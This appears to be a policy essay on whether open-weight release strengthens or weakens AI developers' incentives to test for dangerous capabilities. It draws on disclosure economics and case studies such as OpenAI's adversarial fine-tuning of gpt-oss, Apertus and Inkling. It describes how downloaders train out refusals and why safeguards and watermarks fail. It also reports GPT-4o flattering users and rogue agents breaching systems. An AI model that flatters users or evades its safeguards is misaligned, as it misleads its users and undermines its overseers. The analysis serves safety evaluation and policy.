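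A developer may have to withhold a model after a bad test result even if no law bans the release. In court, a record showing that the developer knew of the danger could increase the share of the harm it has to pay for. If a bad result raised that share from 0.5% to 5%, releasing the model would cost the open developer 500, so it would withhold the model and again lose 2.5 on average by testing. Staff might also leak the result, or the company's own safety policy may require it to withhold a model that scores too high on a test. Companies write such policies so that test results lead to action, but the policies also give a developer that bears little of the harm a reason to avoid the test, or to run one on which the model is unlikely to reach the threshold.

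Closed developers feel this temptation too. At a share of 0.5%, a closed developer that had to withhold a dangerous model would lose 4.75 by testing, because releasing that model closed would have hurt it even less than releasing it openly. In practice, though, a closed developer can often respond to a bad result by strengthening its safeguards and releasing the model anyway. An open developer has fewer remedies and is more likely to have to choose between publishing and withholding, so it loses more from a bad result.

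The loss of 2.5 is small beside earnings of 100, so a modest reward for a good result could outweigh it. If publishing a good result made a safe release worth 3 more, perhaps by reassuring business customers, the open developer would test after all. Strategic ignorance is therefore most plausible where nobody rewards a good result. It is also hard to observe, because a decision not to test leaves few records, and a developer that skips a test to save money behaves the same way as one that fears the result.

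### Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

The best-known economic theory of disclosure predicts that companies selling ordinary products will publish their test results without being required to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that the seller with the best product publishes to stand out from the others. The next best then has the same reason to publish, and so on, until only the worst seller stays silent. This process, called unravelling, depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a result. If some sellers never tested, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. A blank on a model card is similarly ambiguous, because the developer may have run no test or may have withheld a bad result.

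Requiring sellers to publish their test results prevents them from hiding bad ones, but it also gives them less reason to test. Matthews and Postlewaite analysed this problem in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a 1984 working paper that became a journal article in 1985. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish everything it found. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing was free, so sellers in their analysis could not be avoiding tests to save money.

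Polinsky and Shavell's analysis includes the cost of testing. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, buyers bear the harm, and the firm chooses its price. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and suppresses bad ones. Buyers are only moderately suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, because they know that some of these firms never tested.

An example using one of their profit formulas shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a firm earns (10 − *h*)²/4, where *h* is the harm that buyers expect from its product, and the true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If firms must publish their test results, a tested firm earns 25 or 9, an average of 17. An untested firm earns 16, because buyers expect harm of 2, so testing is worth 1. Now suppose that firms may keep silent and that two-thirds of them find it worthwhile to test. Half of the silent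 firms have tested and found a harm of 4, and the other half never tested, so buyers expect harm of 3 from a silent firm. Such a firm earns 12.25. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 25 instead, so testing is worth about 6.4, more than six times as much as when firms must publish.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their analysis, a test always keeps some value even under compulsory disclosure, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. That may not hold for open weights, because a free download has no price to adjust. Most of the people at risk from a pathogen or a cyberattack also don't download the model, so even frank disclosure might not reduce demand. A few downloaders would be more interested in a model if its developer reported that it was dangerous. Disclosure can still matter to business customers, investors and governments, but then the developer's main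 reason to test is how they will respond to the result.

Economists disagree about whether the lost testing is a bad thing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may keep silent test too much from society's point of view, and that they should be required to disclose. Such sellers can profit by advertising good news and hiding bad news, and part of that profit comes from misleading buyers. Polinsky and Shavell found the case more balanced, because more firms test under voluntary disclosure, so buyers hear more good news, and this can outweigh the harm from concealed bad news. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that Shavell's case for compulsory disclosure is weaker when sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, since they watch their models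 improve throughout training. However, too much testing is hardly the main worry when the risk is catastrophic harm to outsiders.

Liability can make the choice of disclosure rule less important. If firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were, Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and compulsory disclosure lead to the same amount of testing. Buyers expect compensation and ignore the risk, while the firm still wants to know what it will have to pay. This corresponds to *s* = 1 in the worked example. If firms pay only when they were careless in making the product, careful firms escape liability and the disclosure rule matters again. The value of *s* therefore depends largely on liability law.

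Stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily help. Dahm and colleagues studied an agency that tries to catch firms hiding bad results and fines those it catches. More inspections and larger fines reduce concealment, but they also reduce testing. A firm that planned to hide bad results has less reason to look for them. Honest firms also have less reason to test. When inspectors search a silent firm and find nothing, the public becomes more confident in it, so a firm can do well without testing. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some concealment, and that more inspection can do harm even when it costs nothing.

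### Why a duty to test changes the result

These effects deter testing only if the firm is free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it could require them to publish everything without discouraging any tests. In the worked example, an open developer that bears 0.5% of the harm and must withhold a dangerous model loses 2.5 by testing. A duty to test would make the developer bear that loss, but society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 495 compared with an untested release, because the test prevents 500 in harm on average and costs 5 in lost earnings.

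Real duties to test are narrower than that. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is poisonous. A firm can comply fully and still not know about risks outside the required tests. The equivalent for an open-weight developer would be a rule that required testing the published model but not what it could do after retraining.

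Even when the topic of a test is fixed, the developer may choose how hard it is. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analysed sellers who pick their own test and can conceal the result. Buyers learn which test a seller took only if the seller publishes the outcome. These sellers favour accurate tests, but among pass-or-fail tests they choose ones that are too easy to pass. A minimum standard makes the published results more informative, but when testing costs differ between sellers, it also leads fewer of them to pay for a test.

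An extension of DeMarzo and colleagues' analysis may help explain why some developers do more testing than others. In it, sellers with private reasons to think well of their product can choose a harder test to distinguish themselves. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test would fit that pattern, since a developer that expected to fail it would have been unlikely to run it and publish the result. But OpenAI also had other reasons to run the test, so it is weak evidence for this explanation. The analysis also assumes that the market pays more for a better result, which is uncertain when a better result means the absence of a dangerous capability.

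### Imperfect tests, conscience and later releases

The worked example assumed a perfect test, but none exists. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

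This matters more for open weights, and it can reverse the earlier result. Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in five and never raises a false alarm. An open developer that bears all the harm would then gain nothing from it. A model that passed would still have about a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is too high when the harm is 10,000, so the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. The same test would be worth 36 to a closed developer that bears all the harm. Permanence therefore makes a mediocre test useless to an open developer that bears all the harm, but that developer withholds the weights rather than publishing them untested.

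By the same calculation, the open developer has a strong reason to test well. Replacing the mediocre test with a perfect one is worth 95 to the open developer and only 9 to the closed one. At a share of 5%, it is worth 4 and nothing, respectively. An open developer that expects to bear the consequences of release should therefore care more about test quality than a closed developer. If it doesn't expect to bear them, it lacks this reason, and it benefits from a test that misses dangerous capabilities if a bad result would oblige it to withhold the model.

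The value of a test also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. At a share of 5%, a perfect test of an open-weight model is worth only 0.4 to a developer that puts the chance of danger at 0.1% instead of 5%. Developers well behind the frontier may sincerely believe the chance is that low. An overconfident developer will skip a test that it would have found valuable had it judged the danger correctly.

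Some developers also care about harm for its own sake. In the example, this concern has the same effect as bearing a larger share of the harm, and with open weights a little of it is enough to change the developer's decision. A developer that legally bears 0.5% of the harm, and cares about the rest about a twentieth as much as it cares about its own money, behaves much like one that bears 5%. It would value the test at about 20. The same concern would not change a closed developer's decision, because the harm from a closed release is smaller. This is perhaps the best reason to expect permanence to encourage testing in practice, since the people who run AI companies often say that they worry about catastrophic misuse, though it is unclear how much that worry affects their decisions when they face a launch deadline.

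Finally, developers release one model after another. In the single-release example, a test run after the weights are public is worth nothing. But a developer with another model in training can still use the result, because the next model will probably share any danger found in the current one. It can also reuse the test, which spreads the cost of building it over several releases. These benefits narrow the gap between what a post-release test is worth for open and closed models, but they don't eliminate it, because closed developers get them too.

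However, repeated testing can discourage developers from publishing their results. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that a seller with a good result may keep it quiet because it fears having to publish a worse one later. AI models generally become more capable with each release, so a developer with a reassuring result this year has reason to expect a less reassuring one next year, and may run both tests without publishing either result.

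## Removable safeguards and what remains to be tested

In the worked example, a developer with a dangerous model could only release or withhold it. A closed developer can usually also release the model with safeguards, and it tests partly to decide how strong to make them. Because downloaders can remove safeguards, an open-weight developer might conclude that it has little to learn from the same tests.

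### What a downloader can remove

Filters and account checks stay on the hosting company's servers, and a hostile user can leave off any filter that the developer publishes alongside the weights. Refusals come with the weights because the developer trains them into the model, but a user can train them out again without necessarily making the model worse at anything else. When OpenAI trained refusals out of gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Retraining a model for an innocent purpose sometimes weakens its refusals by accident.

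Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. They often report that a defence holds for thousands of training examples, but even the best defences fail when other teams attack them with several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Closed models are also vulnerable, mostly to prompts worded to get around refusals, but the company hosting a closed model can study a successful attack and block later ones.

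### Refusal tests and capability tests

The argument is that if downloaders can remove any safeguard, no test result can help an open developer find one that works, so testing can't change anything and is a waste of money.

Removable safeguards are a good reason not to rely on refusal tests. A refusal score applies to the version the developer published, and a determined attacker will use a different one. On OpenAI's set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, human experts scored about 20%, while the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to be better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

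Removable safeguards make capability tests more important to a developer's decision about whether to publish a model's weights. The danger from a hosted model depends on both its capabilities and how well its safeguards hold. Once the weights are public, a determined attacker can remove the safeguards and is limited mainly by the model's capabilities, so a capability test measures most of what the developer needs to know.

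*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the dangerous capabilities available to users, and the increase was greater for larger models. A developer that tested only the version with safeguards would therefore underestimate the dangerous capabilities of its largest models the most.

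OpenAI criticised earlier open-weight releases, including Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the model refused. That is a little unfair to Meta, which also reported trials of what people could do with Llama 3's help. Still, it is tempting for developers to rely on refusal tests, because they are easy to run and more refusal training improves the score, whereas a bad capability result is much harder to fix.

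Attackers can teach a model new skills as well as remove its refusals, so a sceptic might object that even a capability test of the published weights sets no upper limit on what attackers could make the model do. This is true in the extreme case, since an attacker with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch. The evaluator therefore has to assume a budget and a level of skill, then retrain the model as an attacker with those resources would. The result of this adversarial fine-tuning test holds only for attackers no better equipped than the assumed one.

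Such a test can be expensive. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Imitating that attacker on the same budget would cost a developer at least 10 units in the worked example, where a perfect test is worth 20 to an open developer that bears 5% of the harm. Removability may therefore discourage testing by making a good test more expensive, which is a better argument than the claim that testing is pointless. A basic version costs far less. Casper and colleagues estimate that some retraining attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so almost any developer could at least remove the refusals and rerun its existing capability tests.

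### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b was the first prominent test of this kind. The company published the study alongside the model in August 2025, and OpenAI researchers later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and specialist data but could not have built a comparable model alone. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its in-house training system to make two altered versions of the model, one for biology and one for cyberattacks, and released neither.

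For the biology version, OpenAI removed the refusals, trained the model to use a web browser and gave it extra training on biology problems. It then compared the result with human experts, its own closed model o3, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
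|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | About 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly above all three |

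The 80% is the score for a group of experts' most common answers. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and OpenAI notes in the model card that every model it tested beat that score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

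OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models or give them all the same tools. That probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was, so a fairer comparison would probably have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little. The release of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking partway through the testing also supported that conclusion, because OpenAI found them competitive with its retrained model in biology.

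The cyber version gained much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate professional-level set. The score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed 3 points below o3's in the model card's version of the test. No model completed any of five simulated networks unaided. gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and training on puzzles did little to fix that. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

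This was reassuring in August 2025, but cyber evaluation results can go out of date quickly, as Kimi K3's progress through a simulated network a year later suggests.

OpenAI checked that retraining did not take gpt-oss to OpenAI's "High" level of danger. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, and a comparison with rival models suggested that it would not. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The conference version of the abstract instead says that the results led the researchers to believe the release would do limited new harm.

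It is hard to tell whether a bad test result would have stopped OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI says it compared gpt-oss with other open models because it already planned to publish the weights, so the test may partly have served to justify that decision. But the company had defined the High level beforehand and had postponed the launch for more safety tests. A result above that level would at least have been awkward to ignore, particularly after OpenAI had described the experiment to outsiders.

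OpenAI lists several ways the test could have underestimated the danger. The training data was small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were simple. OpenAI did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the test questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the scores don't prove whether the model could help with an attack.

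Outside reviewers improved the biology test somewhat. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw the draft paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill and replaced an outdated virology test. The reviewers had little time, but they made the biology test harder to pass, and a company that only wanted a favourable result would not have invited them to do so.

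### Tests without refusals in 2026

Two developers adopted simpler versions of the method in 2026. Thinking Machines retrained its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested the altered models' chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. It reported that the altered models gave no new help in these areas and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company presents this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but the retraining it describes only removes refusals. OpenAI's test was harder because OpenAI also trained its model to be better at the dangerous tasks.

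Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access to its models. FAR.AI looked for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the models would scheme or sabotage their operators' work. The other two mostly examined behaviour. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI tested how the models treat vulnerable users. These behavioural tests are worthwhile for a product, but anyone who downloads the models can change the behaviour they measure.

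The company published its conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to being a concern. It says it plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop a release, but until it does, outsiders can't tell which result would have kept Inkling's weights private. The assessment shows that a young company can run these tests before an open release, but it is weaker evidence of how well the company ran them or whether it would have acted on a bad result.

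Apertus 1.5 comes from a publicly funded Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The project publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) reason that users can remove any refusals after release, so the team must judge what the model can do without them. For every release candidate, they made a version without refusals and gave outside evaluators access to it. Spiez Laboratory, a government centre for protection against weapons of mass destruction, examined weapons capabilities. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined hacking, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

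The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the evaluators found none complete enough to follow at home and none that added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models. The project treats its own evaluation as a possible reason to block a release, and its safety lead makes a recommendation before the decision.

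The weapons test had a large gap, as it excluded biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues chose this scope because they imagined a moderately skilled person working at home, and biological weapons need specialised equipment. They argue that these weapons matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for medium-sized ones like theirs, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. They may well be right, but biology was where OpenAI found gpt-oss most capable, and Xu and colleagues' test couldn't show whether their own models were dangerous there.

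Their refusal tests show how little they could have learned from such scores. The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that people had written to get around refusals, even before anyone retrained it. Safety training also raised its refusal rate from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous, though some deserved a refusal. Xu and colleagues accept that the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is the model's limited ability.

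### Responding to a bad result

In July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High for biological and chemical danger. The company's framework allows such a launch if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If gpt-oss had reached the same level, filters on OpenAI's servers could not have prevented misuse of downloaded copies.

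Developers sometimes fix a model and test it again. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge drew up plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged the plans. The results informed changes to the model's safeguards, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds set in advance. This approach can work for open weights only if the fix is built into the model and survives retraining, so the follow-up test has to include an attempt to undo the fix.

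In the worked example, suppose a closed developer can add hosted safeguards that cost 20 and remove all the harm. If it bears all the harm (*s* = 1) and doesn't test, it does best by adding them to every model, which earns 80. If it tests, it adds them only to the 5% of models that are dangerous and earns 99 on average, so the test is worth 19. If it bears only 5% of the harm, it would release an untested model without safeguards and expect to earn 97.5. Testing raises this to 99, a gain of 1.5. An open developer can't use hosted safeguards, so the value of its test doesn't change.

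| Share of harm borne | Value of test: open | Value of test: closed, no safeguards available | Value of test: closed, safeguards available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 45 | 19 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hosted safeguards can raise or lower the closed developer's incentive to test, depending on its share. At a share of 5%, they give the developer a worthwhile response to a bad result, so a test that was worth nothing becomes worth a little. At 100%, they reduce the test's value by more than half, because the developer can protect every model without knowing which ones need it. Real safeguards don't stop all the harm, but that makes little difference here. If they stopped only nine-tenths of it, the test would be worth 20 at a share of 100%.

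In both of these rows, the test is worth far more to the open developer, even though that developer has fewer remedies. It has no easy way to protect itself against a danger it doesn't know about, so it relies more on testing. Having fewer remedies therefore need not weaken the incentive to test.

Open-weight release can weaken the incentive to test when a bad result forces the developer to act. Suppose a developer bears only 0.5% of the harm and must make the model safe or withhold it after a bad result. If no safeguards are available, a closed developer loses 4.75 by testing and an open developer loses 2.5. If the closed developer can meet the obligation by adding safeguards for 20, its loss falls to 0.75, while the open developer must still withhold the model and lose 2.5. Removable safeguards therefore give some open developers more reason than closed ones to avoid a test, but only those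 that bear little of the harm and must act on a bad result.

An open developer may be able to delay release or retrain the model instead of withholding it for good. Delay helps if the danger shrinks with time. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become safer to publish once defenders have had time to prepare, and that trusted defenders could use it before the public does. Delay makes most sense for cyberattacks, because software companies can repair the flaws a model finds.

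Retraining lets a developer still release the weights, and Moonshot AI chose it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, reducing the model's hacking ability before the promised release. How well this works depends on how easily someone else could restore the ability. Other teams have quickly undone such changes, so a developer should not count a lower score as a lasting repair until it has itself tried to reverse the change.

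### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Training-data filtering is a more promising remedy because it is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Anyone who downloads and retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which is harder than recovering knowledge the model already has.

In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. In the strictest version they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the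 computing used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance without a list of possible answers. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models had withstood with defences added after the main training. Harmless retraining didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other defences.

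O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not a large number in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 can almost certainly run thousands. They think finding good training material may be the greater obstacle, because even a fairly harmless set of data and questions on such subjects cost more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer. Another type of defence helped with this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both retraining and supplied documents. Their models were small and far from the state of the art, and the tests measured textbook-style knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

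Filtering worked much less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It tested whether the halving had helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

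The two findings are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely, while OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of reducing it. A large model may learn the subject from half the documents. In a 2026 review of the later research, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on how a developer does it, and that the details are hard to compare because developers rarely report in their model cards how much data they removed.

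They also found that the effectiveness of filtering varies by type of harm. Removing a whole field of science or engineering from the training data seems to leave a lasting gap in what a model knows. Filtering has worked less well against narrow scientific topics and against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, that a model can pick up without specialised knowledge. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, because they learn more from each document. Thinking Machines calls filtering an open research question, since a capable model might work out from general knowledge what the developer had removed.

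Filtering data before training costs little, but a developer often learns that its filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again at great expense. That expense gives the developer a strong reason to play down a bad result, or to treat it as a lesson for the next model and publish this one anyway. Testing small trial models or early versions makes more sense, because the developer can still change the data.

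A developer whose filter might fail still needs to test the model before release. If filtering in the worked example halves the chance that an open model is dangerous, from 5% to 2.5%, a perfect test is worth 97.5 to a developer that bears all the harm. That is slightly more than before, because the developer would still bear 250 of harm on average if it published untested, and more models would now pass the test. For a developer that bears 5% of the harm, the value of the test falls from 20 to 10. A developer that believed its filter was perfect would see no value in testing, but it would need a test to find out whether it was right. OpenAI found out how little it had achieved by halving the biology data only when it removed the model's refusals and measured its remaining biology capability.

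## The loss of monitoring after release

A test before release can show what a model is able to do, but not what people will try to do with it. A company that hosts its model can learn this from the requests it receives. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer see those requests. This could lead a developer to test more before release, because it can't rely on catching problems later. It could also lead the developer to test less, because it will rarely hear about the harm or be blamed for it.

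### What a hosting company can see and do

API users normally have accounts, so the hosting company can connect each request to the customer's other requests. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, and staff can look for patterns across accounts. One request to scan a server for weaknesses means little, but a thousand in an afternoon might mean an attack. The company can then close the accounts, warn the victims and block similar requests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic discovered that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It banned the accounts and built a new filter to catch similar activity.

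Companies can also check who customers are before giving them access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even API providers see little of what customers eventually do with a model's output, and that customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override safeguards. Tse and colleagues work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

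A developer knows much less about how people use a model they have downloaded than one it hosts itself. Z.AI's Hugging Face page for its open-weight model *GLM-5.3* lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. The page includes only versions that people chose to publish, and its figures don't show what anyone is doing with the model.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

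In April 2025, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o after an update had been in use for only three days, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's tests had missed the update's tendency to flatter users. The company had told its testers to focus on tone and style, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Staff had discussed the risk of such sycophancy, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no specific test for it before launch.

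ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, had about 500 million users a week, and their complaints exposed the model's sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations and let more people try new versions before launch.

The episode is consistent with both views of monitoring. OpenAI could risk launching without a test for sycophancy partly because it could undo the launch within days. But it also promised better tests because of what it learned after the launch. However, sycophancy is a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, and ChatGPT's users noticed it themselves. Users of an open model could have complained just as much. But someone using a model to plan an attack won't tell the developer that it helped, so the developer is unlikely to learn of that kind of misuse unless it can monitor requests.

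### Monitoring as a substitute for testing

Economists have studied the choice between learning before a launch and learning after it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) describes two phases. In the first, somebody pays for experiments and decides whether to go ahead. In the second, evidence keeps arriving during the activity, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers cases in which some evidence of harm arrives only after the activity begins, when undoing it is costly.

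The second phase, monitoring after release, is of little use to an open developer. In the worked example, a test was worth less to a closed developer that bore all the harm than to an open one, because the closed developer could withdraw a dangerous model. But it can do that only if it notices the harm. Without monitoring, a closed developer would be closer to the open developer's position and would have more reason to test.

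Tse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and testing again when a developer changes how it releases a model. But a developer that bears little of the harm may not follow this advice. OpenAI's extra tests of gpt-oss are evidence that losing control of a model can lead a developer to test more, but the many open releases without published tests suggest that it often doesn't.

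The substitution argument also works better for some dangers than for others. Monitoring can replace a test only if warning signs appear while there is still time to act. Hackers often make many attempts, so a host may notice them early. With a biological weapon, the first unmistakable sign could be an outbreak. Even a closed developer would need to test for that danger before release, so losing the ability to monitor would add less to an open developer's need to test.

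### Monitoring as a guide to testing

Monitoring can make tests more useful by showing developers what real attackers attempt and where they get stuck. A developer without this information might spend its budget on an unlikely threat, or conclude that no threat exists because it has seen no reports of one.

There is little evidence that this feedback leads to more dangerous-capability testing. Anthropic's discovery of the extortion scheme led to a new safeguard, and OpenAI's rollback led to promises of more tests, but those tests were for behaviour, not dangerous capabilities. Open developers can also learn from other companies' monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest studying the abuse of comparable closed models, watching the altered versions that people publish, and sharing warnings across the industry. They acknowledge that these methods do not fully make up for the lost monitoring, but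 a developer that reads about criminals using Claude for extortion still has some idea of what to test in its own model.

### Tracing harm to a developer

A developer can learn from someone else's monitoring, but that monitoring won't make anyone hold the developer responsible for harm done with its own model. If investigators can't tell which model an attacker used, the model's developer is unlikely to pay compensation or lose customers, so it has less reason to prevent the harm.

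*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) describes two incidents that illustrate the difference. Hugging Face investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Separately, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but Axios does not name the underlying model. It may have been a closed model, because people can connect open-source agent software to one.

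Other closed developers have also faced public blame. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during 2026. In September, OpenAI announced it would pause training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. The timing suggests that being identified can change a company's behaviour, though OpenAI may have had other reasons too.

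Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, told Pazzanese that he expects the first such event to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. He defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Investigators could ask the company hosting a closed model for its records, but if the attacker used an open-weight model, they might have to find the attacker's computer.

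Researchers are developing ways to identify models, such as hiding a watermark in the weights or comparing two sets of weights to see whether one derives from the other. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications like compressing a model or merging it with another can make current watermarks undetectable. Comparing all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise checks. Some of these methods also require the weights, which an attacker running a private copy has no reason to share.

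In the worked example, the value of a test to an open model's developer depends on how often investigators trace harm to that model. Suppose a developer pays for half of any harm traced to its model, and investigators always trace harm from closed models. A dangerous closed model causes harm of 1,000, so its developer expects to pay 500, and a perfect test is worth 20 to it. A dangerous open model causes harm of 10,000. If investigators trace that harm one time in ten, its developer also expects to pay 500, and the test is again worth 20. If they trace it one time in twenty, the test is worth 7.5, and at one time in fifty it is worth nothing.

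With these invented figures, the open developer has less incentive to test than a closed one only if investigators are less than a tenth as likely to trace its harm. If open release caused less severe harm, a smaller difference in tracing would be enough. Nobody knows the real figures, but weak tracing could plausibly lead open developers to test less, and the effect of permanence may not outweigh this.

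But identifying the model behind misuse doesn't always lead its developer to test more. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also examined the documents for several image and video models that researchers had linked to deepfakes. None mentioned a tampering test, and only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned curating training data for safety. Stable Diffusion 1.x came out before the problem was widely known, but most of the others came out after. Their developers may have run tests without reporting them, or expected bad publicity to do them little harm.

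### What hosts can still see

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves, so hosting companies still see much of the use of these models. Even when compressed, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A developer can monitor the customers of its own API, and other hosts see the requests sent to their services. Hugging Face can see which altered versions people upload.

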